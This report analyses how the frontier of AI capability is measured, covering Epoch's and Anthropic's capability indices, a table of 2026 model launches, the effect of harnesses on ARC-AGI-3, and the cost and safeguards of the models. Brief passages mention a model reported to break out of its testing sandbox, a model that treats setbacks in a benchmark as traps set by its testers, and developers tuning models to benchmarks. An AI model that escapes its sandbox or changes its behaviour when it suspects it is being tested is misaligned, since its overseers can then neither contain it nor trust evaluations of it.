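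Removing models seems to do less harm than removing tests. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) uses item response theory to estimate the difficulty of individual questions in mathematics and programming benchmarks from the answers of 12 models. The researchers repeated the calculation 12 times, leaving out a different model each time. The new estimates closely matched the original ones, with an average correlation of at least 0.97 on every benchmark. This supports the idea that difficulty is a stable property of a question, at least for models like the 12 in the study.

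Epoch and Anthropic do not have results for individual questions for most of their data. Ho and colleagues therefore use a model's average score on each benchmark. They point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering each as a separate test would roughly double its influence on the scores without adding any new information. How benchmark creators group their questions can thus affect which model ranks first.

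Anthropic calls benchmark selection its greatest source of uncertainty and says that a different reasonable selection could emphasise or play down the strengths of Mythos Preview. It uses the benchmarks it regularly tracks, which avoids choosing tests to suit a particular model, but it acknowledges that this is a selection too. A company tends to track the abilities it is trying to improve, so its index will reflect those priorities.

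Hard benchmarks are also scarce. Most of those in Anthropic's data are below Mythos Preview's level, so few of them help to estimate its score precisely, and its error bars are large. This problem is worst at the frontier, because the best model has almost no benchmarks above its level, while a middling model has many both above and below.

Developers may also tune their models to particular benchmarks or publish only favourable results. Epoch AI reduces selective reporting by running some tests itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which publish unfavourable results too. To check for tuning, Ho and colleagues compared capabilities calculated from nine recent benchmarks that leading developers had publicly reported with capabilities calculated from ten that they had not. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks. Chance could easily explain this difference,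 but it is nearly as large as the 0.14 units between o3 and GPT-5. Tuning would change the order of models only if some developers did it more than others, and Epoch sees some evidence that developers who publish their models' weights optimise more aggressively.

Finally, the scores describe each model at its best. Anthropic treats each configuration of a model, such as with or without step-by-step reasoning, as a separate model and keeps only the configuration with the highest AECI. Where a model had several results under different test conditions, Ho and colleagues used the highest. This is reasonable for measuring a frontier, which concerns what models can do, but it favours models tested under more conditions, because each extra test is another chance of a lucky result.

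### When a gap is too small to decide

Checking whether two models' uncertainty ranges overlap is a common but crude way to compare them. In Epoch AI's data on frontier models, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 144.63 (range 142.62 to 147.29), and OpenAI's o3, released about two weeks later, scores 147.06 (range 145.34 to 148.51). The ranges overlap, but if the errors in the two scores are independent and normally distributed, the probability that o3 is better is about 92%.

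The same calculation gives a very different answer for GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5, which have almost the same score. Even in the edition of Epoch's table that ranks GPT-5.5 Pro higher, the probability that it is really ahead is about 52%, which is too low to justify announcing a record.

Both percentages are approximate because the errors are not fully independent. If Epoch overestimates a hard benchmark's difficulty, for instance, the scores of both leading models may be too high, and subtracting one from the other cancels part of the error. It is better to compare the two models within each repetition of the calculation. If one model scores higher in, for example, 97 of Anthropic's 100 repetitions, the order is fairly secure on those benchmarks even if the published ranges overlap.

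Consistency across tests can also be evidence that one model is better than another. Two equally good models should each win about half of the tests. If the results are independent, a particular one of them has only a 0.6% chance of winning at least 10 out of 11. A small lead on almost every test is therefore much stronger evidence than the same overall lead produced by one or two outstanding results.

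A running maximum is biased upward because, among models of about equal ability, the one with the most favourable error sets the record. If two models have exactly the same ability and each score has a typical error of two points, the higher score will on average be about 1.1 points too high. The next model then has to beat an inflated score and may miss the record despite being slightly better. The list of records can also change later, because Epoch recalculates all the scores together whenever new results arrive, so a model's score can shift even if nobody has tested it again.

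Anthropic gives no numerical error range for Opus 4.8's AECI, so it is uncertain how reliable the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview is. For a lead of 2.8 points to be 95% certain, each score would need a 95% range of no more than about 2.4 points either side, if the errors are independent and similar in size. The actual ranges may be wider. Anthropic described the error bars of Mythos Preview as "quite large" when it had 25 evaluations, and with only 11 they would be about one and a half times as wide if each evaluation contributed an independent error of similar size.

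There is still good evidence that Opus 4.8 is below the frontier, because Mythos Preview also leads on Anthropic's other tests, by a wide margin in exploit development. Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.7 is smaller. A difference of 1.4 AECI points would be weak evidence by itself, but Opus 4.8 did better on nearly every evaluation, which makes a narrow lead credible.

Other evidence can also suggest that the index understates the gap between two models. Anthropic's August Risk Report covers an internal model called Model 2, which is only 1.5 AECI points ahead of Mythos 5. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz equates this lead with about a month of progress, but he suspects that the true lead is larger because Model 2 did much better on a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers. He guesses that the company did not give Model 2 the wide range of general skills that raise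 a model's index score.

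## Which releases of 2025 and 2026 set a new maximum?

Twelve major launches by Anthropic and OpenAI between April and November 2026 are documented well enough to classify. Seven of them raised the developer's own frontier, at least among the models it had disclosed. One, Claude Opus 4.8, raised only the public frontier, and Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI disagree about whether it did even that. Three raised neither, and Claude Opus 5.5 is too close to its predecessors for a clear verdict. The verdicts for 2025 rest mostly on test scores, and OpenAI set most of that year's records on Epoch's index.

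### Twelve launches in 2026

In the table, two versions of one model, such as Fable 5 and Mythos 5, count as one launch, as do models that a company released together. A verdict is "stated" if the developer gave it and "inferred" if it follows from test scores or the developer's choice of comparison.

| Date (2026) | Launch | Access | Compared with | New maximum for the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
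| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | Restricted | Earlier Anthropic models | Yes, stated |
| 16 April | Claude Opus 4.7 | General | Mythos Preview | No, stated |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro | General | GPT-5.4 Pro, on the ECI | Yes, inferred |
| 28 May | Claude Opus 4.8 | General | Mythos Preview | No, stated |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | General (Fable), restricted (Mythos) | Every model Anthropic had trained | Yes, stated |
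| Late June | Claude Sonnet 5 | General | The Opus and Mythos lines | No, stated |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | General | Fable 5 | No, stated |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | General (Fable), restricted (Mythos) | No model named in the verdict | Yes, stated |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | General | GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes, inferred |
| Late September | Claude Opus 5.5 | General | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Unclear |
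| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | General (Fable), restricted (Mythos) | The 5.1 models and Opus 5.5 | Yes, inferred |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | General | GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 | Yes, inferred (Astra only) |

How large an advance a new maximum represents depends on which earlier model it is compared with. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 scored far above Opus 4.8 on tests such as exploit development, but only modestly above Mythos Preview. In AI research, Mythos 5 was on the company's expected trend line. On topics that the safeguards don't block, someone who moved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 therefore gained more than Anthropic had gained since April.

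The "yes" for the November models is inferred, because Anthropic made a weaker claim for them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as upgrades with "improvements in areas like coding, reasoning, and vision". Test results support the inference. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of the 1,829 previously published software vulnerabilities in a benchmark. Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off found 81.3%, or about 150 fewer. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1. These are cybersecurity results that Anthropic chose to publish. Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.2 first on its broader index, which is better evidence of a general advance.

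Opus 5.5 is the hardest release to classify, because its results were so close to those of the 5.1 models. Anthropic later compared Mythos 5.2 with it in both the vulnerability benchmark and the 16-hour exercise with scientists. The company may have chosen Opus 5.5 because it had been its best model since September, or only because it was the most recent. If it was the best, eight of the twelve launches set a new maximum.

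The verdicts on OpenAI's models are less secure, because they rest on comparisons with models that the company had already released. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra at roughly 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls GPT-6.2 Astra "our new frontier model for your hardest projects" and reports gains over GPT-6 Astra on several tests:

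- 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, which consists of professional tasks with several steps
- 6.2 points on GDPval v2, OpenAI's internal test of long projects in fields such as consulting and finance
- 9 points on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, which tests scientific work on a command line

OpenAI chose these tests, but a model that outperforms its predecessor on all three, and costs less on at least two, is very probably better.

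OpenAI's Sol models are a cheaper line for everyday work. GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on a programming benchmark at about a fifth of the cost, but it did not set a new maximum. The table omits two earlier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, because OpenAI's later announcements mention them only as baselines. GPT-5.6 Sol was probably the company's best released model before GPT-6 Astra, since OpenAI measured Astra against it. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 5.3 points below GPT-6.2 Sol on GDPval v2, which doesn't establish whether it was above or below GPT-6 Astra.

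There is even less evidence about Google's recent models. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Gemini 4 Neon, from November, was slightly better than Gemini 4 Carbon at about 17% lower cost per task. This result does not show whether either is stronger than Gemini 4 Argon, another model in the family.

### When the comparison model changes

Anthropic compared Opus 4.8 with its most capable model, but compared Opus 5 with its most capable general-access model. A model that doesn't surpass the best general-access model can't set a new maximum, but one that does may still be weaker than a model without general access.

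Even if Anthropic had written that Opus 5 was more capable than any of its general-access models, the developer frontier might still have been higher. Anthropic's statement about Opus 4.8 showed that the company had a stronger model it was not selling to the public, whereas a comparison with Fable 5 doesn't show whether it has one.

The statement that Opus 5 is "not more capable overall" also combines several comparisons with different models. Anthropic used these in the Opus 5 card:

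| Area | Compared with | Result for Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall capability | Fable 5 | Not more capable |
| Automated AI research | Mythos 5 | Comparable |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Mythos 5 | Comparable or slightly better on automated tests, but judged weaker |
| Finding software vulnerabilities | Opus 4.8 | Better |
| Exploiting software vulnerabilities | Mythos 5 | Substantially weaker |

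The verdict in the weapons row involved considerable judgement. On the automated tests alone, Opus 5 would have been level with Mythos 5 or slightly ahead, but Anthropic concluded from additional evidence that Mythos 5 was still stronger. Anthropic also reported that Opus 5 set records on several third-party benchmarks and beat Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on some evaluations. Someone who gave those tests more weight could reasonably have called Opus 5 a new maximum.

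In September, Anthropic described Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of "our latest and most capable large language model", which is a claim about the developer frontier.

In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam at about 5% of the cost. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that OpenAI ran Astra at its "xhigh" setting and Fable at its maximum. It also notes that Astra's score covers all 122 tasks, while Fable's covers only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks that used a fallback model.

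The settings don't appear to favour Astra, which has a "max" setting above the one OpenAI used. The tasks missing from Fable's score are a bigger problem. If they were unusually hard, they lowered only Astra's score and its true lead is larger, but if they were easy, its lead is smaller. Comparing the two models on the same 113 tasks would remove this uncertainty, although it would leave out tasks on which Fable's users receive answers from a weaker model.

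### Stronger models that already existed

At four of the twelve launches, Anthropic certainly had a stronger model than the one it was releasing. Mythos Preview was stronger than Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and Mythos 5 was stronger than Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.

Mythos Preview may no longer have been Anthropic's best model when the company released Opus 4.8 on 28 May. Mythos 5 came out only 12 days later, after extensive testing, so a nearly finished version probably existed by then. Opus 4.8 was below the frontier either way, but if that version did exist, the gap was larger than the comparison with Mythos Preview suggests.

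Some of the positive verdicts are uncertain for the same reason. Anthropic's August Risk Report covered Model 2, the internal model 1.5 AECI points ahead of Mythos 5. Model 2 may already have existed when Opus 5 came out in July, but Anthropic compared Opus 5 with general-access models, so the comparison would not show this. In September, Anthropic called the 5.1 models its most capable, so either they were at least as good as Model 2 or the company was not counting unreleased models. Mowshowitz reports that Mythos 5.2 is a variant of an internal Model 3 and that there is also a Model 4. If Model 4 was already stronger by 9 November, Mythos 5.2 set a maximum only among Anthropic's released models. This doubt does not apply to Mythos 5, because Anthropic compared it with every model it had trained.

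Outsiders have less information about OpenAI's internal models. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the company's first public model with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. An internal model could have reached that level earlier.

### Epoch's list of public records

The ECI covers a longer period, including 2025, and applies the same method to every company. GPT-4 led the index for about a year until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, according to The Decoder. The median lead since then has been about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1, which was in first place at the start of 2025, had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months.

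The following table applies the running maximum to Epoch AI's scores from June 2026, starting with o3. It includes the "Pro" models, versions of OpenAI's main models that score higher on the index.

| Date | Model | Developer | ECI | Gain over previous record | Days until next record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147.10 | – | 113 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.00 | 2.90 | 61 |
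| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 150.48 | 0.48 | 42 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.43 | 2.95 | 23 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.72 | 1.29 | 56 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 155.85 | 1.13 | 28 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.91 | 2.06 | 49 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.29 | 3.38 | Still first in June |

A 113-day lead for o3 conflicts with Epoch's statement that o1 had the second-longest lead, so Epoch must have counted another leader between o3 and GPT-5. The most likely candidate is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which matches o3's score to two decimal places.

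The leads are short partly because OpenAI updates its models often and partly because its rivals are close. Six new records followed GPT-5, and in four of them one OpenAI model replaced another. Google interrupted OpenAI's run for 23 days with Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 also beat the old record on 5 February 2026, with a score of 155.55, but OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex on the same day with a slightly higher score.

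Many releases raised a company's own frontier without raising the public one. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 155.07 in February 2026, up from 153.43 for Gemini 3 Pro, but GPT-5.3 Codex had scored higher two weeks earlier. In 2025, Anthropic's Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 each beat the company's earlier models on the index but trailed the leader at the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 raised neither frontier. It scored 149.84, which is 0.16 points below GPT-5, a difference far too small to show that it was weaker.

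The ECI also gives a misleading picture of Anthropic's own frontier in 2026, because Mythos Preview, the company's best model for two months, does not appear among the record-setting models. Of eleven Anthropic models on the index, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Fable 5 in June 2026, all but Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 beat every earlier Anthropic model with a score. But two of those nine, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, are models that Anthropic places below Mythos Preview. The index shows four consecutive Anthropic records between February and June 2026 (Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5), while the strongest model inside the company went from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.

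### How the set of models changes the count

Whether Fable 5 set a public record depends on which edition of Epoch's index is used and whether the Pro models are included. Anyone can pay to use the Pro models, so they count towards the public frontier as defined here. But someone comparing companies' standard products might leave them out.

Without the Pro models, Fable 5 sets a clear record, 2.37 points above GPT-5.5. Opus 4.7 also sets a record, with 156.31 against 156.22 for GPT-5.4, and would have led for one week until GPT-5.5 appeared. In the count at the start of this section, Opus 4.7 would move from "neither frontier" to "only the public frontier", leaving two launches in each group. Its lead of 0.09 points is well within the margin of error, so the count can change because of a difference too small to show that Opus 4.7 was better than GPT-5.4.

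Whether Opus 4.8 set a new maximum depends on the choice between the ECI and the Artificial Analysis index. Anthropic judged Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 weaker than models it had already released, so neither could raise the overall public frontier while those models remained available.

Epoch's June scores predate every launch from Sonnet 5 onwards, so 161.29 was the record in June but may not have been in November. The Artificial Analysis index provides partial evidence for the later months. Fable 5.2 took first place, and Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI second after the release of GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later. On that index, GPT-6.2 Astra beat OpenAI's earlier models but not the best public model. OpenAI reports that it beat both on Agents' Last Exam.

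### Access and the public frontier

A company can also raise the public frontier by changing what it lets people do with its models, without training a better one. In July, for example, Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same cyber safeguards as Fable 5, except that it let all users search source code for vulnerabilities with Opus 5. An ordinary customer could therefore get more help with that task from Opus 5 than from Fable 5, although Fable 5 was the stronger model overall.

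Anthropic loosened the restrictions further in November. Help Net Security reports that in early testing Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. When Fable 5.2 blocks a biology request, Opus 5 answers instead. Opus 4.8 answers blocked cybersecurity requests, so the best answer Fable's general users can get to those still comes from a model released in May.

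Many more organisations can also now get access to Anthropic's frontier Mythos models than could use Mythos Preview in April, although access is still restricted. In June, Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing. By November, organisations could apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Claude Enterprise customers outside the cybersecurity programme could also use it through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities.

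## Can a model that is weaker overall be the strongest at something?

Yes, because an overall score combines results from many fields, so two models with the same score can have very different strengths. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave it 61 points on its general index, the same as the model it replaced. But The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports large differences on individual tests. Astra was better at long office projects, and its hallucination rate on a knowledge test was 51%, down from 92%. It did worse on banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents.

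### Dominance

One model dominates another if it is at least as good in every domain and better in at least one. If c_i(m) is the capability of model m in domain i, then a dominates b when c_i(a) ≥ c_i(b) for every i and c_i(a) > c_i(b) for at least one i. In the following invented example, neither model dominates the other:

| Model | Coding | Office work | Cybersecurity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
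| A | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| B | 90 | 75 | 60 | 75 |

Model A has the higher average, but Model B is the best at coding. The frontier across the three domains is 90, 80 and 80, and neither model reaches all three scores.

Which model has the higher average depends on how much each domain counts. Without cybersecurity, B would lead by 82.5 to 80. With all three domains included, B overtakes A if coding makes up more than five ninths of the total and the other two share the rest equally. If A dominated B, no choice of weights could put B ahead. A model that dominates another is therefore better for every user, but a ranking by average holds only for people who accept its weights.

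In practice, dominance is hard to establish from test results. Suppose model A is better than model B on all of 14 tests, but chance puts them in the wrong order 10% of the time on each. B will then appear to win at least one test about 77% of the time. A large win, or several wins on related tests, is therefore much better evidence that a model leads in a domain than a single narrow win.

### How Opus 5 compares with Fable 5 and Mythos 5

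Anthropic says Claude Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. But the two models can be compared on 14 tests in the results summary Anthropic published with Opus 5, and Opus 5 scored higher on nine. It scored lower on the other five, four of them by less than a point. For one of the 14 tests, Anthropic used a score from Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.

The table shows some of these results, together with two cybersecurity tests that Anthropic reported separately and ran with safeguards off.

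| Test | Opus 5 | Fable 5 or Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierBench (science and engineering on a command line) | 43.3% | 33.8% (Fable) |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 26.0% | 17.4% (Fable) |
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | 70.6% | 66.1% (Fable) |
| SWE-bench Pro (fixing real software) | 79.2% | 80% (Fable) |
| HealthBench Professional (clinical tasks) | 59.8% | 66.0% (Mythos) |
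| CyScenarioBench (multi-stage cyber operations) | 33.7% | 47.0% (Mythos) |
| Firefox 147 (complete browser exploits) | 52.4% | 88.4% (Mythos) |

Opus 5 also scores slightly higher on the AECI, with 162.1 against 161.3 for Mythos 5. That is nominally the highest score Anthropic had measured, but the company considers the two models statistically indistinguishable. The 95% ranges are 158.0 to 167.3 for Opus 5 and 157.3 to 165.4 for Mythos 5. If the errors are independent, the probability that Opus 5 is really ahead is only about 60%.

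The index and the 14 tests don't show why Anthropic considers Opus 5 no better overall, partly because none of the tests covers cybersecurity, where Opus 5 is furthest behind. It is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding software flaws but much worse at exploiting them. On Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, which gives a model fully patched open-source software and no clues, Opus 5 made some progress on 79.4% of targets and Mythos 5 on 80%, but Opus 5 produced only 4 complete exploits, compared with 13 for Mythos 5.

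The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found no such gap. It judged an early version of Opus 5 to be about as capable as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview at attacking small, weakly protected company networks. The results probably differ because the institute's simulated networks contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so an attacker can get far without writing a difficult browser exploit. Two models can therefore perform similarly on one kind of cyber task and very differently on another.

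The institute also tested models on a simulated attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview, an older model, completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. No other model the institute tested has completed it, including Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers more capable overall.

Anthropic compared Opus 5 and Mythos 5 on six AI research tasks, and each did better on three. On a difficult version of one task, Opus 5 sped up a language model's training code by a factor of 14.2, compared with 8.4 for Mythos 5. It was worse at forecasting and at building a compiler (a program that translates code into a form computers can run). Anthropic also did not see the jump in staff use that it would expect if Opus 5 were much more useful for research than its test scores suggested.

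On a benchmark for designing new proteins, Opus 5 scored 42.5% and Mythos 5 scored 41.4%. Anthropic then gave each model 24 hours and a notional $10,000 project to plan by itself. The goal was to design 30 proteins that bind to one target but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. An early version of Opus 5 made two attempts. In one it delivered 17 unranked designs after abandoning part of the goal, and in the other it delivered nothing. Both times it got stuck checking its own work. Three runs are too few to measure the gap, but they suggest that Opus 5 has a weakness in long, open-ended projects that the shorter benchmark did not reveal.

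Even the scoring rule can change which model leads. On HealthBench Professional, Opus 5's raw score was 73.4%, ahead of Mythos 5's 70.3%. Mythos 5 leads in the table above because the table's scores include a penalty for long answers.

### One underlying model, different safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so any difference between their abilities comes from the software around them. Fable 5 uses classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and responses, and Opus 4.8 stands in for it when they intervene. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scores about as well as Opus 4.8 where the classifiers intervene and about as well as Mythos 5 elsewhere.

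Safety classifiers can affect comparisons even on tests that have little to do with security. When Anthropic ran FrontierBench itself, Fable 5 scored 33.7% and Opus 5 scored 44.4%, but the classifiers intervened in 26% of Fable 5's attempts and only 4% of Opus 5's. If the affected attempts were of average difficulty and scored 18.7%, the same as Opus 4.8, then Fable 5 scored about 39% on the rest and Opus 5 about 45%. On that rough estimate, safeguards account for about four points of the 11-point gap, and Opus 5 is still ahead.

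Anthropic uses Mythos 5.1 to measure the underlying model's capabilities and Fable 5.1 to measure what the general public gets, so Mythos results are better evidence about the developer frontier and Fable results about the public frontier. Published comparisons sometimes mix results with and without safeguards. On OfficeQA, a test of questions about old US Treasury documents, Opus 5 scored 78.1% with its safeguards on, and Mythos 5 scored 79.0% without them.

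A developer can also restrict a model's abilities during training, and removing the safeguards then does not restore those abilities. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic limited the gains of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in some skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving language model architectures. They perform roughly on par with Opus 5.5 at these skills, though Anthropic let its new flagship improve in other areas.

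### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day

The software that connects a model to a test, called a harness, can affect the test score as much as the model does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. It scores higher if it needs few moves compared with human players. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. It published both results on the day Astra launched.

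The two harnesses differ in what they carry over from one request to the next. ARC Prize's Standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction, which shortens a long history by summarising it.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already argued that memory was the problem. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time, and it dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI had an obvious interest in that result, but ARC Prize later found a large effect with Astra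 too.

ARC Prize tried six levels of reasoning effort with each harness. These are three of them, with the cost of the whole run:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

Astra scored higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. The better results also cost less.

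Astra's 62.7% shows how it compares with other models under the same minimal conditions, while its 99.9% shows what it can do with the memory features its developer built for it. Any developer who uses OpenAI's models can turn on those features, so the higher score fairly describes what customers can get. But it is not fair to compare it with the score of a model that ran without equivalent features. The Next Web notes that many articles, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the comparable score for Astra is 62.7%.

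But the harness explains only part of the result. With the same two kinds of memory feature, Sol reached only 38.3% on the public games, which were easier for it than the semi-private ones in Astra's test. Getting close to 100% still required a much better model. However, The Next Web reports that a harness built by Nvidia took Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level, so enough supporting software may make up for a weaker model on this test.

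Which model leads depends on the harness. In his review of Fable 5.2, Mowshowitz gives its scores as 79% with the Standard harness and 97.7% with a provider's harness. This puts it ahead of Astra with the Standard harness but slightly behind with a provider's harness. The Standard result is more informative because both models score too close to the maximum with a provider's harness to distinguish them well.

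### Cost as a second axis

A new model can advance the Pareto frontier of capability against cost without setting a capability record. If it matches an existing model's capability at a lower price per task, it raises the highest capability available on a small budget, so people can do more for the same money.

Claude Opus 5.5 had this effect relative to Fable 5.1 on two tests, if its price is close to that of earlier Opus models. Fable 5.2, which Mowshowitz describes as considerably cheaper than Fable 5.1, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, while Opus 4.8 costs $5 and $25. Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, against 55.8% for Fable 5.1. On ProgramBench, which tests whether a model can rebuild a program without seeing its source code, Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% and Fable 5.1 scored 87.6%. These results don't settle which model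 is stronger overall.

OpenAI's cheaper Sol line made a similar gain. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured GPT-5.6 Sol at 37% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and GPT-6 Astra at 56%. GPT-6.1 Sol later scored 58.2% on a public leaderboard for the same test. The figures come from different testers, so the two-point lead over Astra means little, but the rise of about 21 points within the Sol line is too large to dismiss. A customer could now get roughly Astra's performance on command-line work from a Sol model.

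Token prices are a poor guide to what a model costs to use. Astra costs two and a half times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, but at maximum effort on a set of coding tasks it used a third as many tokens. Artificial Analysis put its cost at $7.09 per task, about 15% more than Sol's. On Artificial Analysis's general index, Astra cost 75% more. Cost per task is therefore a better measure, and cost per successful task is better still. On AutomationBench, Opus 5 at medium effort solved 24% of tasks at $0.89 per attempt, or about $3.70 per success. Fable 5 solved 17.4% at more than twice the cost per attempt, or over $10 per success.

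A new version of a flagship model can also cost less to use. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 matched or exceeded Fable 5 on coding tasks at roughly half the cost.

### How the choice of test changes the size of a lead

Fable 5.2 is clearly the stronger model overall in comparison with Opus 5.5, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the test. On the ECI, Fable 5.2 scores 173.4, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is second with 169.8. Opus 5.5 must therefore be at least 3.6 points behind if Epoch has scored it. The individual results that Mowshowitz lists range from a large lead to a clear deficit:

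| Test | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 74.6% | 58.7% | +15.9 |
| STEM professor bench | 61.8% | 53.7% | +8.1 |
| CursorBench 4.0 (coding) | 60% | 58% | +2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 67.6% | 66.4% | +1.2 |
| DRACO (research reports) | 87.7% | 88.3% | −0.6 |
| ProgramBench | 85.6% | 91.2% | −5.6 |

The gap between two models' scores would vary from test to test even if each model had only one underlying level of ability, because scores rise more steeply with ability on some tests than on others. By Epoch's estimated slopes, a gap of 3.6 ECI points corresponds to about 19 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 7 on WeirdML for models that score around 50%. However, different slopes could not put the stronger model behind. Opus 5.5's 5.6-point lead on ProgramBench therefore suggests that it is better at that kind of work, unless chance explains the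 result.

Mowshowitz finds Fable 5.2 no better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes but much better for difficult, complex or long tasks. The science results support this view, as does a large gain he reports on the Remote Labor Index, a test of freelance projects. Anthropic similarly recommends that customers use Opus 5.5 at medium effort for most tasks and Fable 5.2 for the hardest technical projects.

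Task length alone does not explain the pattern. Opus 5.5 leads on ProgramBench, which has long tasks, and on AA-Briefcase, which simulates office projects lasting several weeks. Fable 5.2 did poorly on Vending-Bench too, in which a model runs a simulated vending business for a year. Andon Labs, which runs the test, found that Fable 5.2 paid 40% more for goods and often treated ordinary setbacks as traps set by the testers. The result may reflect how the model behaves when it suspects a test more than it reflects its business skills.

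The same gap can also look small or large depending on how it is expressed. On Anthropic's vulnerability benchmark, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of the vulnerabilities and Opus 5.5 found 81.3%. Mythos 5.2 therefore leads by 8.3 percentage points, which means it found 10% more vulnerabilities and missed 44% fewer. The reduction in misses may matter most to someone defending a network.

Developers can choose to publish the tests that favor their model. Willison observed that Astra seemed to beat Fable on most of the benchmarks OpenAI reported at launch. At the time, Astra scored five points below Fable 5.1 on the general index from Artificial Analysis, an outside company. Both results may be accurate, since OpenAI and Artificial Analysis chose different tests.

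### Which claims need which comparison

An overall score suits claims about the general level of models, such as how fast the frontier is moving or whether one generation is better than the last. No single domain can measure that general level for long, because its tests saturate and developers may focus on it for a while. Anyone making such a claim should still name the index and its version.

A claim about a particular use requires results from that domain, measured with the price and safeguards the user will face. A claim that a model poses no new danger also requires results from the relevant domains, because the risk depends on specific abilities and a model may have one of them without being strong overall.

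"Does not advance the frontier" can mean that a model sets no overall record or that it sets no record in any domain. The first claim is defensible for Opus 5, but the second, much stronger claim is false, because Opus 5 had the highest scores of any model on two independent leaderboards for office work, and its 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 was about four times the previous best.

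## Does a stronger model's safety assessment cover a weaker one?

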